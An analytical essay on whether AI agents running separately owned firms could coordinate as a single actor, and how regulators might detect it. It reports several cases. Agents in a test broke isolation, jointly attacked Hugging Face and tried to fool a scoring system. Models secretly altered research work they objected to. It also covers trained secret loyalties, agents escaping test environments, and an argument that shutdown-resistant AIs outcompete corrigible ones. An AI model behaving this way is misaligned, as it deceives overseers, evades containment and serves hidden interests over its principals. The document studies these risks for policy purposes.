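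Dai thinks enforcing deals is a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than reaching them. Suppose two countries both know that the stronger has a 90% chance of conquering the weaker, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by settling the outcome with a ten-sided die at the same odds. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could attack anyway. That would raise the weaker country's risk of conquest to 99%, so the weaker country has no reason to agree. If AIs merged into one, no separate party would remain to break the agreement.

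Dai inferred that AIs that can merge will not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people cannot rely on such laws to protect them too. Dai also inferred that an AI that lets its owner correct it or shut it down may be unable to merge with one that does not, which would put owners who insist on control at a competitive disadvantage.

If the agents of the chip, robot and power firms merged with equal weight on each firm's profit, all three firms would have a profit weight of 1 and the supplier would refuse the 30. An agent might even agree to the merger out of its own firm's interest, if it had to decide before anyone knew which firm would get the tempting offer. But today's language models have no separate utility function that an engineer could take out and average with another. Critics also pointed out that software that can copy itself may be able to break promises and escape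 punishment more easily than people can. Dai replied that AI designers will be able to try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that competition will favour those that coordinate well. That may be right in the long run, but a firm's agent would also need the power to replace the software that runs the firm, and no owner has an obvious reason to grant it.

Dai's argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) does not depend on utility functions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Larger companies have an advantage in many industries, but companies eventually stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Employees hide information, pursue their own careers and need supervision. Dai argued that a company whose workers were all AIs loyal to its chief executive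 would avoid almost all of the costs that come from people wanting different things, and could therefore grow much larger. Merged monopolies could also charge each other only the cost of production. In the example, the merged firm would supply chips and power internally for nothing and sell robots at 6. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy, and he thought that some countries might nationalise their industries to achieve this.

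This is a good argument that acting as one would be advantageous, but it predicts very large companies and state monopolies, which ownership records would plainly show.

Under Dai's proposal, a company that offers an AI as chief executive could promise to coordinate all the firms that hire it, without changing who owns them. In the three-firm example, the firms would gain from coordinating, but each would do best if the other two signed up and it stayed out. If the chip maker and robot maker sign up and the power supplier doesn't, the provider's best combined charge for its two clients is 4, and the supplier also charges 4. The supplier then earns 16, while the clients earn 8 each, less than the 9 they each made without the service. The provider could solve this by starting the service only once all three have signed, so that a firm that refuses gets 9 instead of 16.

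If a provider openly advertised a service that coordinated competitors, firms would join because they expected to gain. The service would therefore begin as collusion among willing clients, much like the alleged hub-and-spoke arrangements with pricing vendors. It would become a single actor only if the provider could later impose losses on a client that was unable or unwilling to leave. The advertising would also give prosecutors good evidence of an agreement.

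### Where a common aim could come from

Identical instructions do not by themselves give agents a common aim. If 20 owners each tell a copy of one model to maximise "my firm's profit", each copy works for a different firm, and the copies are rivals. They would share an aim if they were all told to get as many robots built as possible, whichever firm builds them. For the firms to act as one, their agents would have to be given a shared aim of this kind, or be made to serve a single controller, and put that ahead of their owners' instructions.

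The developer could instruct the AI agents running the firms to pursue one aim. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that companies that deploy agents routinely add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the user writes. The paper compares this with the legal duty of loyalty, under which a human agent must pass on all the benefits of its work to the person it acts for. Secret instructions that conflict with the user's could breach that duty. Values acquired in training can have a similar effect. For example, an agent might choose a supplier for its promise to end animal cruelty when the user only wanted a good deal.

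Changing a standing instruction is the easiest way for a developer to control many firms at once, because the developer could change it for thousands of customers in a day. This method is also the easiest to expose, because the instruction exists as text, employees know about it, and a court can order the developer to produce it. The change would not affect customers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

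A loyalty trained into the model itself would leave no such text. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a secret loyalty as one where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) says the beneficiary could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. It classifies such loyalties by how many situations activate them and by how freely the model can choose what to do. The models range from one that takes a single prepared action when triggered by a fixed phrase to one that constantly assesses its situation and uses its own judgment to help the beneficiary.

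Running 20 manufacturers for somebody's benefit would require a loyalty near the broad end of both scales. The loyalties researchers have deliberately built so far, in open-weight Qwen models, are narrow. But a narrow loyalty could still help its beneficiary. If every copy preferred one chip maker whenever its price was within 5% of the cheapest, each of the 20 firms would pay a little more for chips, and the chip maker would gain a lot of business without the copies needing to contact one another.

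The nearest case in a deployed model, which may have been accidental, is xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Nobody showed that Grok favoured Musk's companies in business decisions, but the case shows that copies of a model can defer to one person across conversations without that person telling them to. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes another possible accident, in which a badly designed training reward makes a model loyal to the developer's chief executive.

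Copies could also share a goal that serves no person. In tests that Anthropic described in 2026, some models secretly altered research work because they objected to the experiment. An aim from training can therefore override the operator's wishes, at least occasionally. If the agents of 20 manufacturers all objected to the same supplier, they could all stop buying from it at once, which would amount to a boycott that nobody had organised. But a shared objection only determines what the agents refuse, and each could otherwise go on competing for its own firm. To run the chip, robot and power firms as one, the agents would need a positive goal by which to weigh one firm's sacrifice against another's gain.

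A developer's instruction is the most practical of these sources today. A hidden loyalty would best fit the definition of a single actor, because the beneficiary supplies the missing ranking. A goal that arose by accident would be the hardest to trace, since no one would know about it, but it is also the least likely to favour the same firms everywhere. The evidence for each source consists of small tests and isolated incidents. No published case shows separately owned companies losing money over a long period because their AI systems served someone else.

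### Dividing work and keeping to a plan

There is better evidence that AI agents can work together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 participants, about 700 of which joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. The agents worked out conventions for claiming jobs and stopping harmful ones, although the arrangement sometimes broke down into conflict.

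Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. This resembles the power supplier's sacrifice, but many of these agents had little to lose. They often had tasks they judged impossible, and the agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left. All of them were also pursuing the same goal, a general way to fool the test's scoring system. The activity lasted for days and dwindled after its main coordinators' runs ended. A plan for factories and power stations would have to last for years, through software updates and staff changes.

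Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, studied a small part of this behaviour under controlled conditions in the autumn of 2026. They gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation and needed the other's half to reach the answer. For example, one might have to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number that only the other agent could work out.

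With GPT-6 Astra, both agents submitted the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs. A colleague who rebuilt the experiment from a written description got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store that looked identical, both versions scored 0 of 50. Much depended on one ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents read something another had written in all 50 runs with this instruction but in only 1 of 50 without it, because none of them then looked at the store again after the partner had written to it.

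Models varied a great deal in how often they used one another's results. Claude Sonnet 5 and the Gemini models rarely or never did, mainly because they seldom wrote any down. When the researchers put the missing number in the store beforehand, all four models they tested this way, including Sonnet and one Gemini model, found it and nearly always gave the right answer. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency not to share results is no safeguard, and that companies should separate agents' storage and record who wrote each entry.

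The study shows that information passed between agents and changed their answers, but not that any agent meant to communicate. GPT-6 Astra wrote down its half as often in a private store as in a shared one, as would be expected if it were taking notes for itself. That comparison can't rule out intent, because the agents could not tell the two kinds of store apart. Their written reasoning is more informative. Only 21 of the 381 agents that read a partner's or another agent's entry while working on a shared calculation ever referred to another party, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did.

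The agents also had no conflict of interest, since sharing a number helped both at no loss to either. But a robot maker's agent that found a chip maker's costs in a shared data store could use them to bargain harder. Separate companies seldom share a data store unless they use the same vendor's system.

AI agents coordinate less well with partners built on other models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested independently developed agents in very simple coordination games. Even leading models struggled, largely because they reasoned poorly about what their partner believed. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues' account of these results, agents did well with copies of their own model and badly with other models. A group of agents from several developers would therefore have more trouble coordinating than 20 copies of one model. Even for copies,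 most of the evidence on competing firms comes from small markets, where coordination tended to weaken as the number of sellers grew.

### Whether people can prevent AI systems from colluding

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent collusion even between AI systems far more capable than themselves. He was writing about systems that answer questions and check one another's answers, and he listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder. Those conditions can also be applied to the 20 manufacturers.

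| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | 20 manufacturers using copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | There are few | There are many | Harder |
| Effect of one defector | The plan survives | The plan fails | Depends on whether others can replace its output |
| Likeness | They have similar histories and goals | They differ or have opposed roles | Easier |
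| Communication | Anyone can contact anyone | Few channels exist | Easier if they trade with one another |
| Decisions | They repeat and others can see them | Each is a single, hidden move | Easier for prices, harder for private contracts |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone has it | Designers withhold it | Uncertain |

Drexler pointed out that designers have practical reasons to choose the conditions that make collusion harder. For example, different systems catch one another's mistakes, and limited communication makes a large system easier to manage. He claimed that some arrangements of AI systems would not collude, and objected that people had dismissed the whole approach without a strong argument that all arrangements would.

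When Drexler returned to the subject in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied. He argued that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to expect that people can get them to betray one another. He said the entities could predict how the others think and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate, and might also find a strategy nobody had thought to block. He offered no proof, and he accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems can perform a task at a superhuman level without being agents with goals of their own, and that ruling out a promising approach requires something like a theorem.

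Whether Yudkowsky's argument applies to firms depends largely on his condition that every participant does better by cooperating. The chip, robot and power firms meet it when each charges 2. The supplier that refuses 30 and earns 12 does not, if its agent pursues its owner's goals. The argument would cover that supplier only if the agent had goals of its own that the robots served, so it cannot also be the reason to believe that the agent has such goals. Drexler's argument relies on a designer who can choose varied systems and restrict their contacts, but nobody designs a market, and each manufacturer may pick the most popular model for sensible reasons.

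Another objection to the idea that a single actor could emerge suddenly is that the ability to coordinate grows by degrees. Current AIs can't merge, and they may become only moderately better than people at coordination before firms give them much more authority. Control would then concentrate gradually, and people could notice the harm and pull back before it became extreme. This is a good reason to doubt an overnight change, but even a small amount of coordination can have a large effect. In the two-firm pricing example, a profit weight of 0.5 produces 64% of the extra profit that a single owner would make. To pull back in time, people would also need a way to measure how concentrated control has become.

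### What owners, auditors and rivals could do

The power supplier's owner would object to earning 12 if she knew about the offer of 30, and the data centre has a strong reason to call her if the supplier's agent turns that offer down. Owners can replace an agent more easily than a human chief executive, and Stevens's figures suggest that staff still oversee most AI work. But staff who check tasks one at a time may miss a pattern across them. An agent that pays slightly more to buy from another member of the group can cite reliability or faster delivery, and that explanation might be true.

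Financial auditors might not help, because they check whether the accounts are accurate, and the figure of 12 is accurate. Testing the model also has limits. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question the model and read its answers had difficulty detecting narrow loyalties in small models. Even AI companies have had trouble keeping agents apart. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that these companies could no longer guarantee, under current systems, that agents would not band together and escape from test environments. An ordinary manufacturer has far less expertise.

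Competition would put more pressure on a group whose members made large sacrifices. The 20 manufacturers outside it could take the business that its members gave up, and lenders might refuse credit to a member whose profits kept falling. The power supplier would also be an attractive takeover target, because a buyer could pay a price based on profits of 12, replace the agent and sell the power for 30. The group could prevent this by paying the supplier to stay, but then the supplier would no longer be making a sacrifice. Small losses would attract much less attention. In the earlier example with unequal costs, joint control reduced the higher-cost firm's profit by only about 12%, and its owner could easily blame the loss on a slow year.

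## How joint behaviour could be detected when ownership shows nothing

Suppose an investigator finds that both firms in the two-firm market charge 4.80. If production costs nothing, the competitive price is 4, so 4.80 looks suspicious. But any of these situations would produce it:

- The firms share an investor, and each manager gives the rival's profit a weight of 0.5.
- The firms have no investor in common but use similar agents, each of which expects the other to copy its price changes with probability 0.5. As shown earlier, this leads to the same price as an equal profit weight.
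- The firms collude tacitly. If undercutting would send the price back to 4 for good, a firm does better to keep charging 4.80 as long as it values the next period's profit at 22% or more of this period's.
- Both firms use a program that overestimates demand by a fifth.
- The firms compete normally, and each unit costs 1.20 to make.

Economists call this an identification problem. The data fit several explanations, and collecting more of the same data does not help. The investigator has to find circumstances in which the explanations predict different prices.

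### What demand shifts can reveal

To estimate how firms compete, an economist needs prices, sales and some event that changes demand without changing costs. Not every such event is useful. Suppose the firms compete normally, but the cost of making one more unit rises with output and is always a sixth of the number of units sold. Each firm sells 7.2 units at a price of 4.80, so the last unit costs 1.20. Compare these firms with a pair that has no costs and a profit weight of 0.5:

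| Demand | Price with a profit weight of 0.5 | Price with competition and rising costs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Higher: the 12 in the sales formula becomes 15 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| More sensitive to price | 3.73 | 4.20 |

When buyers want more, both pairs raise their price to 6, so the investigator cannot tell them apart. In the last row, a price-comparison website has made buyers more sensitive to price, and each firm now sells 16.8 − 3 × (own price) + (rival's price). At a price of 4.80, each firm would still sell 7.2 units, but the two pairs choose different prices.

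In *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, Matsumura and Otani (2026) prove a general version of this for firms that sell identical goods. They describe conduct with a number that runs from 0, for firms that take the market price as given, to 1, for firms that maximise joint profit. An economist can work out that number from data on prices and sales only if shifts in demand change both the slope and the intercept of the demand curve. The proof assumes that the economist knows the demand curve and that the data contain no noise, so real investigations are harder.

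Economists often compare two theories of conduct, using an instrument, something that affects mark-ups but not costs. Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023) show in *Testing Firm Conduct* that this comparison cannot tell the theories apart if the instruments are weak. They tried several commonly used sets of instruments on the question of who sets retail prices, and some were too weak to give an answer.

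Even when a test favours one of two theories, both could be wrong. In the breakfast cereal study, Backus and colleagues found that ordinary profit maximisation fitted the data better than common ownership did. Yet *Estimation of Industry Conduct in Differentiated Products Markets* found strong evidence of partial price coordination in the same industry. The median manufacturer's margin was 20.8% above the level that competition would imply, and rose to 38.1% above it after a merger in 1993. Both findings could be right, because manufacturers can coordinate for reasons unrelated to their shareholders.

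These tests are more informative about the cause when they compare groups of firms with different links. In their study of American rents, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) found that the data were more consistent with coordination among landlords who used the same software, but not between landlords who used different software, which points to the vendor. They caution that this is not forensic evidence of collusion. Pooled information can change rents even if nobody colludes, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a model to separate the two effects.

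If two firms are identical, a shared investor and similar agents produce the same pricing equation, so no shift in demand can distinguish them. A change at only one firm could reveal the difference. For example, if the second firm's unit cost rises from 0 to 1, the firms will charge 4.87 and 5.33 with a shared investor and a profit weight of 0.5, but 4.93 and 5.27 with similar agents. Each firm's price differs by only 0.06 between the two cases, which ordinary week-to-week variation would easily hide in real data.

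### Screens for stable or parallel prices

A screen is a first check that needs few resources. An authority feeds in price or bid records from many markets and gets a list of the markets that look unusual.

One kind of screen looks for unusually stable prices. If the unit cost rises by 1 at both firms in the two-firm market, the price rises by 0.67 under competition and by 0.50 under a single owner, so coordinated prices move less. But long contracts also keep prices stable. Pricing software can also make prices more variable, as it did with rents, so this screen would have missed the landlords who used the software.

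Other screens look for prices that move together, but honest competitors' prices also do this because they react to the same news. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in auctions where companies bid to assemble the next batch of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. They used 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days and removed the part of each bid that public information could explain. The remaining parts were still so correlated across ordinary pairs of bidders that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above 0.50 to 0.81, and a longer record would not lower that threshold. They also proved that a test of one firm's prices at a time can miss coordination, however much data is available.

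A screen can also look for prices that rise while sales fall. This pattern is more suspicious for hotel rooms than for flats, because a hotel can never sell last night's empty room. An independent landlord may have good reason to leave a flat empty this month and let it next month, perhaps at a higher rent. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), two US courts found that landlords who kept rents up as vacancies rose would have been acting irrationally without collusion, but that finding is too strong.

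### How rivals respond to one price cut

Suppose one firm's price drops from 4.80 to 4.20 for a reason unrelated to the market, such as a typing error. The other firm's next price depends on why both were charging 4.80:

| Explanation for 4.80 | Other firm's next price |
|---|---|
| Competition with a unit cost of 1.20 | 4.65 |
| Programs that overestimate demand by a fifth | 4.65 |
| Shared investor, profit weight 0.5 | 4.58 |
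| Tacit collusion with a return to 4 as punishment | 4.00 |
| Copies that cannot see each other's prices | 4.80 |

The test identifies punishment well, but it barely distinguishes firms that share an investor from firms that compete normally. It can also produce false positives, because some programs cut prices even when a rival raises its own, and false negatives, because prices can stay high without any threats.

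Suitable price cuts are also hard to find, because firms usually cut prices when costs or demand have changed, and those changes affect their rivals too. An authority with access to the software could make the cut itself in a copy of the system, or examine the program's whole strategy. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) does the latter by drawing the strategy as a network. Its measures include the average number of steps between points in the network, and how many points lead directly to the one where the agents settle. The best measures had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with an index of collusion based on profits. They therefore account for about a third to just under half of the variation in the index, which is enough to choose which firms to investigate but not to convict one. Most authorities would first need a legal right to see the strategies.

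### Simulating the agents

An investigator can also rerun the language-model agents. This requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and the data it received. The investigator can then see what prices the agents choose, and how those prices respond when one thing is changed at a time, such as a firm's costs or the model its rival uses.

Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann (2026) propose such simulations as a tool for competition authorities (paper announced in Stanford Computational Antitrust Project, *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*, April 2026). In their simulated market with two sellers, the agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. But the results depended on whether the simulation ran in English or Portuguese and whether the agents could communicate. A defendant could therefore argue that a small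 difference between the simulation and the real system explains the result. The simulation also needs a realistic model of customers and rivals, which brings back the problem of estimating demand.

Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that agents' stated reasoning is not enough to show whether they collude, so reading it cannot replace other methods of detection.

### Signs of a common controller

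To show that firms are a single actor, an investigator has to look at how they are run and what they give up for one another, because even a perfect test for coordinated prices would show only that the prices were coordinated.

**Updates and outages.** Suppose a developer updates its model and only 20 of the 40 manufacturers change their prices that day. Those 20 clearly depend on the same software, but this doesn't show that they are acting jointly, because copies competing on behalf of different firms would also have changed together. An outage can reveal more. If staff take over for a day and prices fall from 4.80 towards 4, the software was keeping prices up. If prices were high because the unit cost is 1.20, competent staff will also charge about 4.80. The test fails if staff leave the previous day's prices in place.

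An auction experiment by Xu and colleagues provides the closest evidence on how visible such a link might be. They gave each of 20 models three different prompts and removed the effect of everything an auditor could see about the items for sale. The remaining parts of the bids had an average correlation of 0.053 between two agents that used the same model, and almost exactly zero between agents that used different models. The similarity from a shared model is weak enough that, for a single pair of firms, it could be distinguished from chance only after about 1,400 decisions, or nearly four years of daily prices. It is also far below the correlation of 0.50 that honest bidders could reach in the Ethereum auctions. A sudden change on the date of an update should be easier to see than this constant background similarity.

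**Transfers.** A single actor may sacrifice one member's profit to help another, as when the power supplier turned down the data centre. An investigator would compare the prices suspected members charged each other with those outsiders offered at the time. Tax authorities already make a similar comparison when related companies trade. Any one deal may have an innocent explanation, so the investigator would need to find many deals that favoured the same firms, and no later compensation for the firms that lost out.

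**Accounts and infrastructure.** Using the same AI supplier is weak evidence of joint behaviour. According to the French Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Even if the three had equal shares, two firms choosing independently would pick the same one of them nearly a quarter of the time. The evidence is much stronger if firms with different owners use one billing account, one set of passwords or one hidden set of standing instructions. A vendor that manages many clients might have an innocent reason for sharing an account, but the investigator would still know whom to ask.

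This kind of evidence can change measured concentration. In the Ethereum auctions, Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators, which made the Herfindahl-Hirschman index nearly three and a half times as high. One operator can lawfully bid under several names, and its bids look the same as those of conspirators. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to detect conspiracies. This count is also useful for the 40 manufacturers, provided that nobody treats a shared model as proof of a shared decision-maker.

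**Investment.** Some investments make sense only if another firm makes a matching one. Suppose the robot maker can build a factory for 100, which will be worth 140 if the chip maker also expands and 60 if it does not. An independent robot maker would normally want a supply contract before building. If both firms build at the same time with no contract or public announcement, someone may have planned for both. But firms sometimes gamble on each other's growth, and large investments are so rare that an investigator may have only one or two to examine.

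### Why most alarms would be false

Hidden coordination is probably rare, so even a good test can flag mostly innocent firms when an authority applies it widely. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 groups of firms are coordinated, and a test flags 90% of the coordinated groups and 5% of the others. It will flag 9 coordinated groups and about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged groups are coordinated.

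A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate and the authority applies it to the 509 groups, about 33 remain, of which a quarter are real. After a third such test, 8 or 9 groups remain and about 85% are real. But two price screens often make the same mistake, for example when a rise in costs moves every firm's prices together. A price screen followed by a check of billing accounts works better, because a rise in costs does not affect whether firms share account passwords.

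The authority also has to decide which groups to test. An industry of 40 firms contains 780 pairs, so testing every pair with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 39 false alarms. The same industry contains about 138 billion possible groups of 20, which is too many to search, so an investigator has to start from a known link, such as a shared vendor, model or account.

### Registers, data limits and a mix of models

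An authority could set up a register of models by requiring each firm to report which model and version makes its important decisions, who writes the instructions and whose account it runs on. The authority would then have a short list of groups of firms to test, and it could check what each group did on the date of an update. But a register could not reveal a common aim, and firms that use several models or update them often would have to report constantly. The United States has just abandoned a much simpler register of company owners because it was too burdensome.

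A public register of which rivals run the same model might even encourage the behaviour it was meant to expose, because several language models cooperate more when they are told that another agent is similar to them. A confidential register would avoid this. A cheaper option is to make firms keep the information and hand it over only during an investigation.

Limits on pooled data like those in the RealPage settlement are fairly easy to write and audit. They may make software slower to lower rents in a downturn, although Calder-Wang and Kim's study does not show how much that responsiveness depended on pooled data. The limits would not address agents that watch public prices, or copies of the same AI system that make matching decisions without shared data.

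Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should ask whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives, as well as their algorithms, more alike. This is sensible, since prices in their experiments were lower when firms differed in how heavily they discounted future profits, but not when their models differed in size. Requiring firms to buy different models is less promising, because markets with mixed models have sometimes been about as collusive as markets with a single model, and some firms would have to use a worse or more expensive product.

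There are also too few suppliers. If the 40 manufacturers divided themselves as evenly as possible among three suppliers, the groups would have 14, 13 and 13 members. If each group then acted as one firm, the concentration index would be about 3,340, compared with 2,625 when 20 firms act as one and the other 20 stay independent. Variety among firms that use the same model may be easier to achieve. Firms can write their own instructions, and Xu and colleagues found that agents' bids became less alike as the randomness of the model's output increased. But with more randomness, firms will sometimes charge the wrong price.

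### What regulators proposed in 2026

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said in *AI and collusion* (March 2026) that it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, partly with its own AI agents. It advises firms to audit their pricing software, test how it responds to differently worded prompts, and consider adding explicit instructions not to collude. Companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm can now apply for leniency, and informants can receive up to £250,000. The CMA did not propose a register of models.

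Leniency and rewards work only if somebody knows about the collusion. They suit cases like the CMA's investigation of Hilton, IHG and Marriott, which, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, concerns whether they shared pricing data through a tool run by the data company CoStar. If 20 copies of a model drift into matching decisions, there may be no informant. A market investigation fits this situation better, because the CMA may be able to remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit.

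EU law can also deal with separate firms that act as one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted in September, explain that firms can hold a dominant position collectively without an agreement or structural link between them. Four conditions must be met. The firms must be able to reach a common policy and to see whether the others keep to it. Each must have a reason not to depart from it, although the Commission does not have to prove that anyone ever retaliated against a firm that did. Competitors and customers must be unable to disrupt the arrangement.

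The Commission notes that it has rarely used these rules against tacit coordination, but that algorithms may lead to more such cases. The 20 manufacturers might still avoid liability. The 20 firms outside the group could undercut them, and the last condition would then not be met. The group's combined share is also exactly 50%, and the Commission treats a collective share as a sign of dominance only above that level. Dominance itself is not illegal, so the Commission would also have to show an abuse, such as driving out competitors or charging excessive prices.

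The French authority recommended making it easier for users to switch between AI agents and connect them with other services. That could help firms leave a dominant supplier, though it could equally help them all switch to the same new one.

American officials have put more weight on existing law. According to Mondaq's *Old crime new code*, a Justice Department official argued in May that collusion becomes easier to detect as firms use more software. This is plausible when firms share a vendor, because prosecutors can examine its records and code, but less convincing when separate agents never exchange anything. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* argues that California's new law on shared pricing tools leaves the same gap. It considers wider liability and a specialised regulator, but concludes that waiting may be the most realistic course while the technology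 is changing quickly.

The evidence disappears while investigators wait, because developers retire old models and firms delete their logs. An investigator in 2029 could not rerun the agents that set prices in 2026 unless somebody had been required to keep them.
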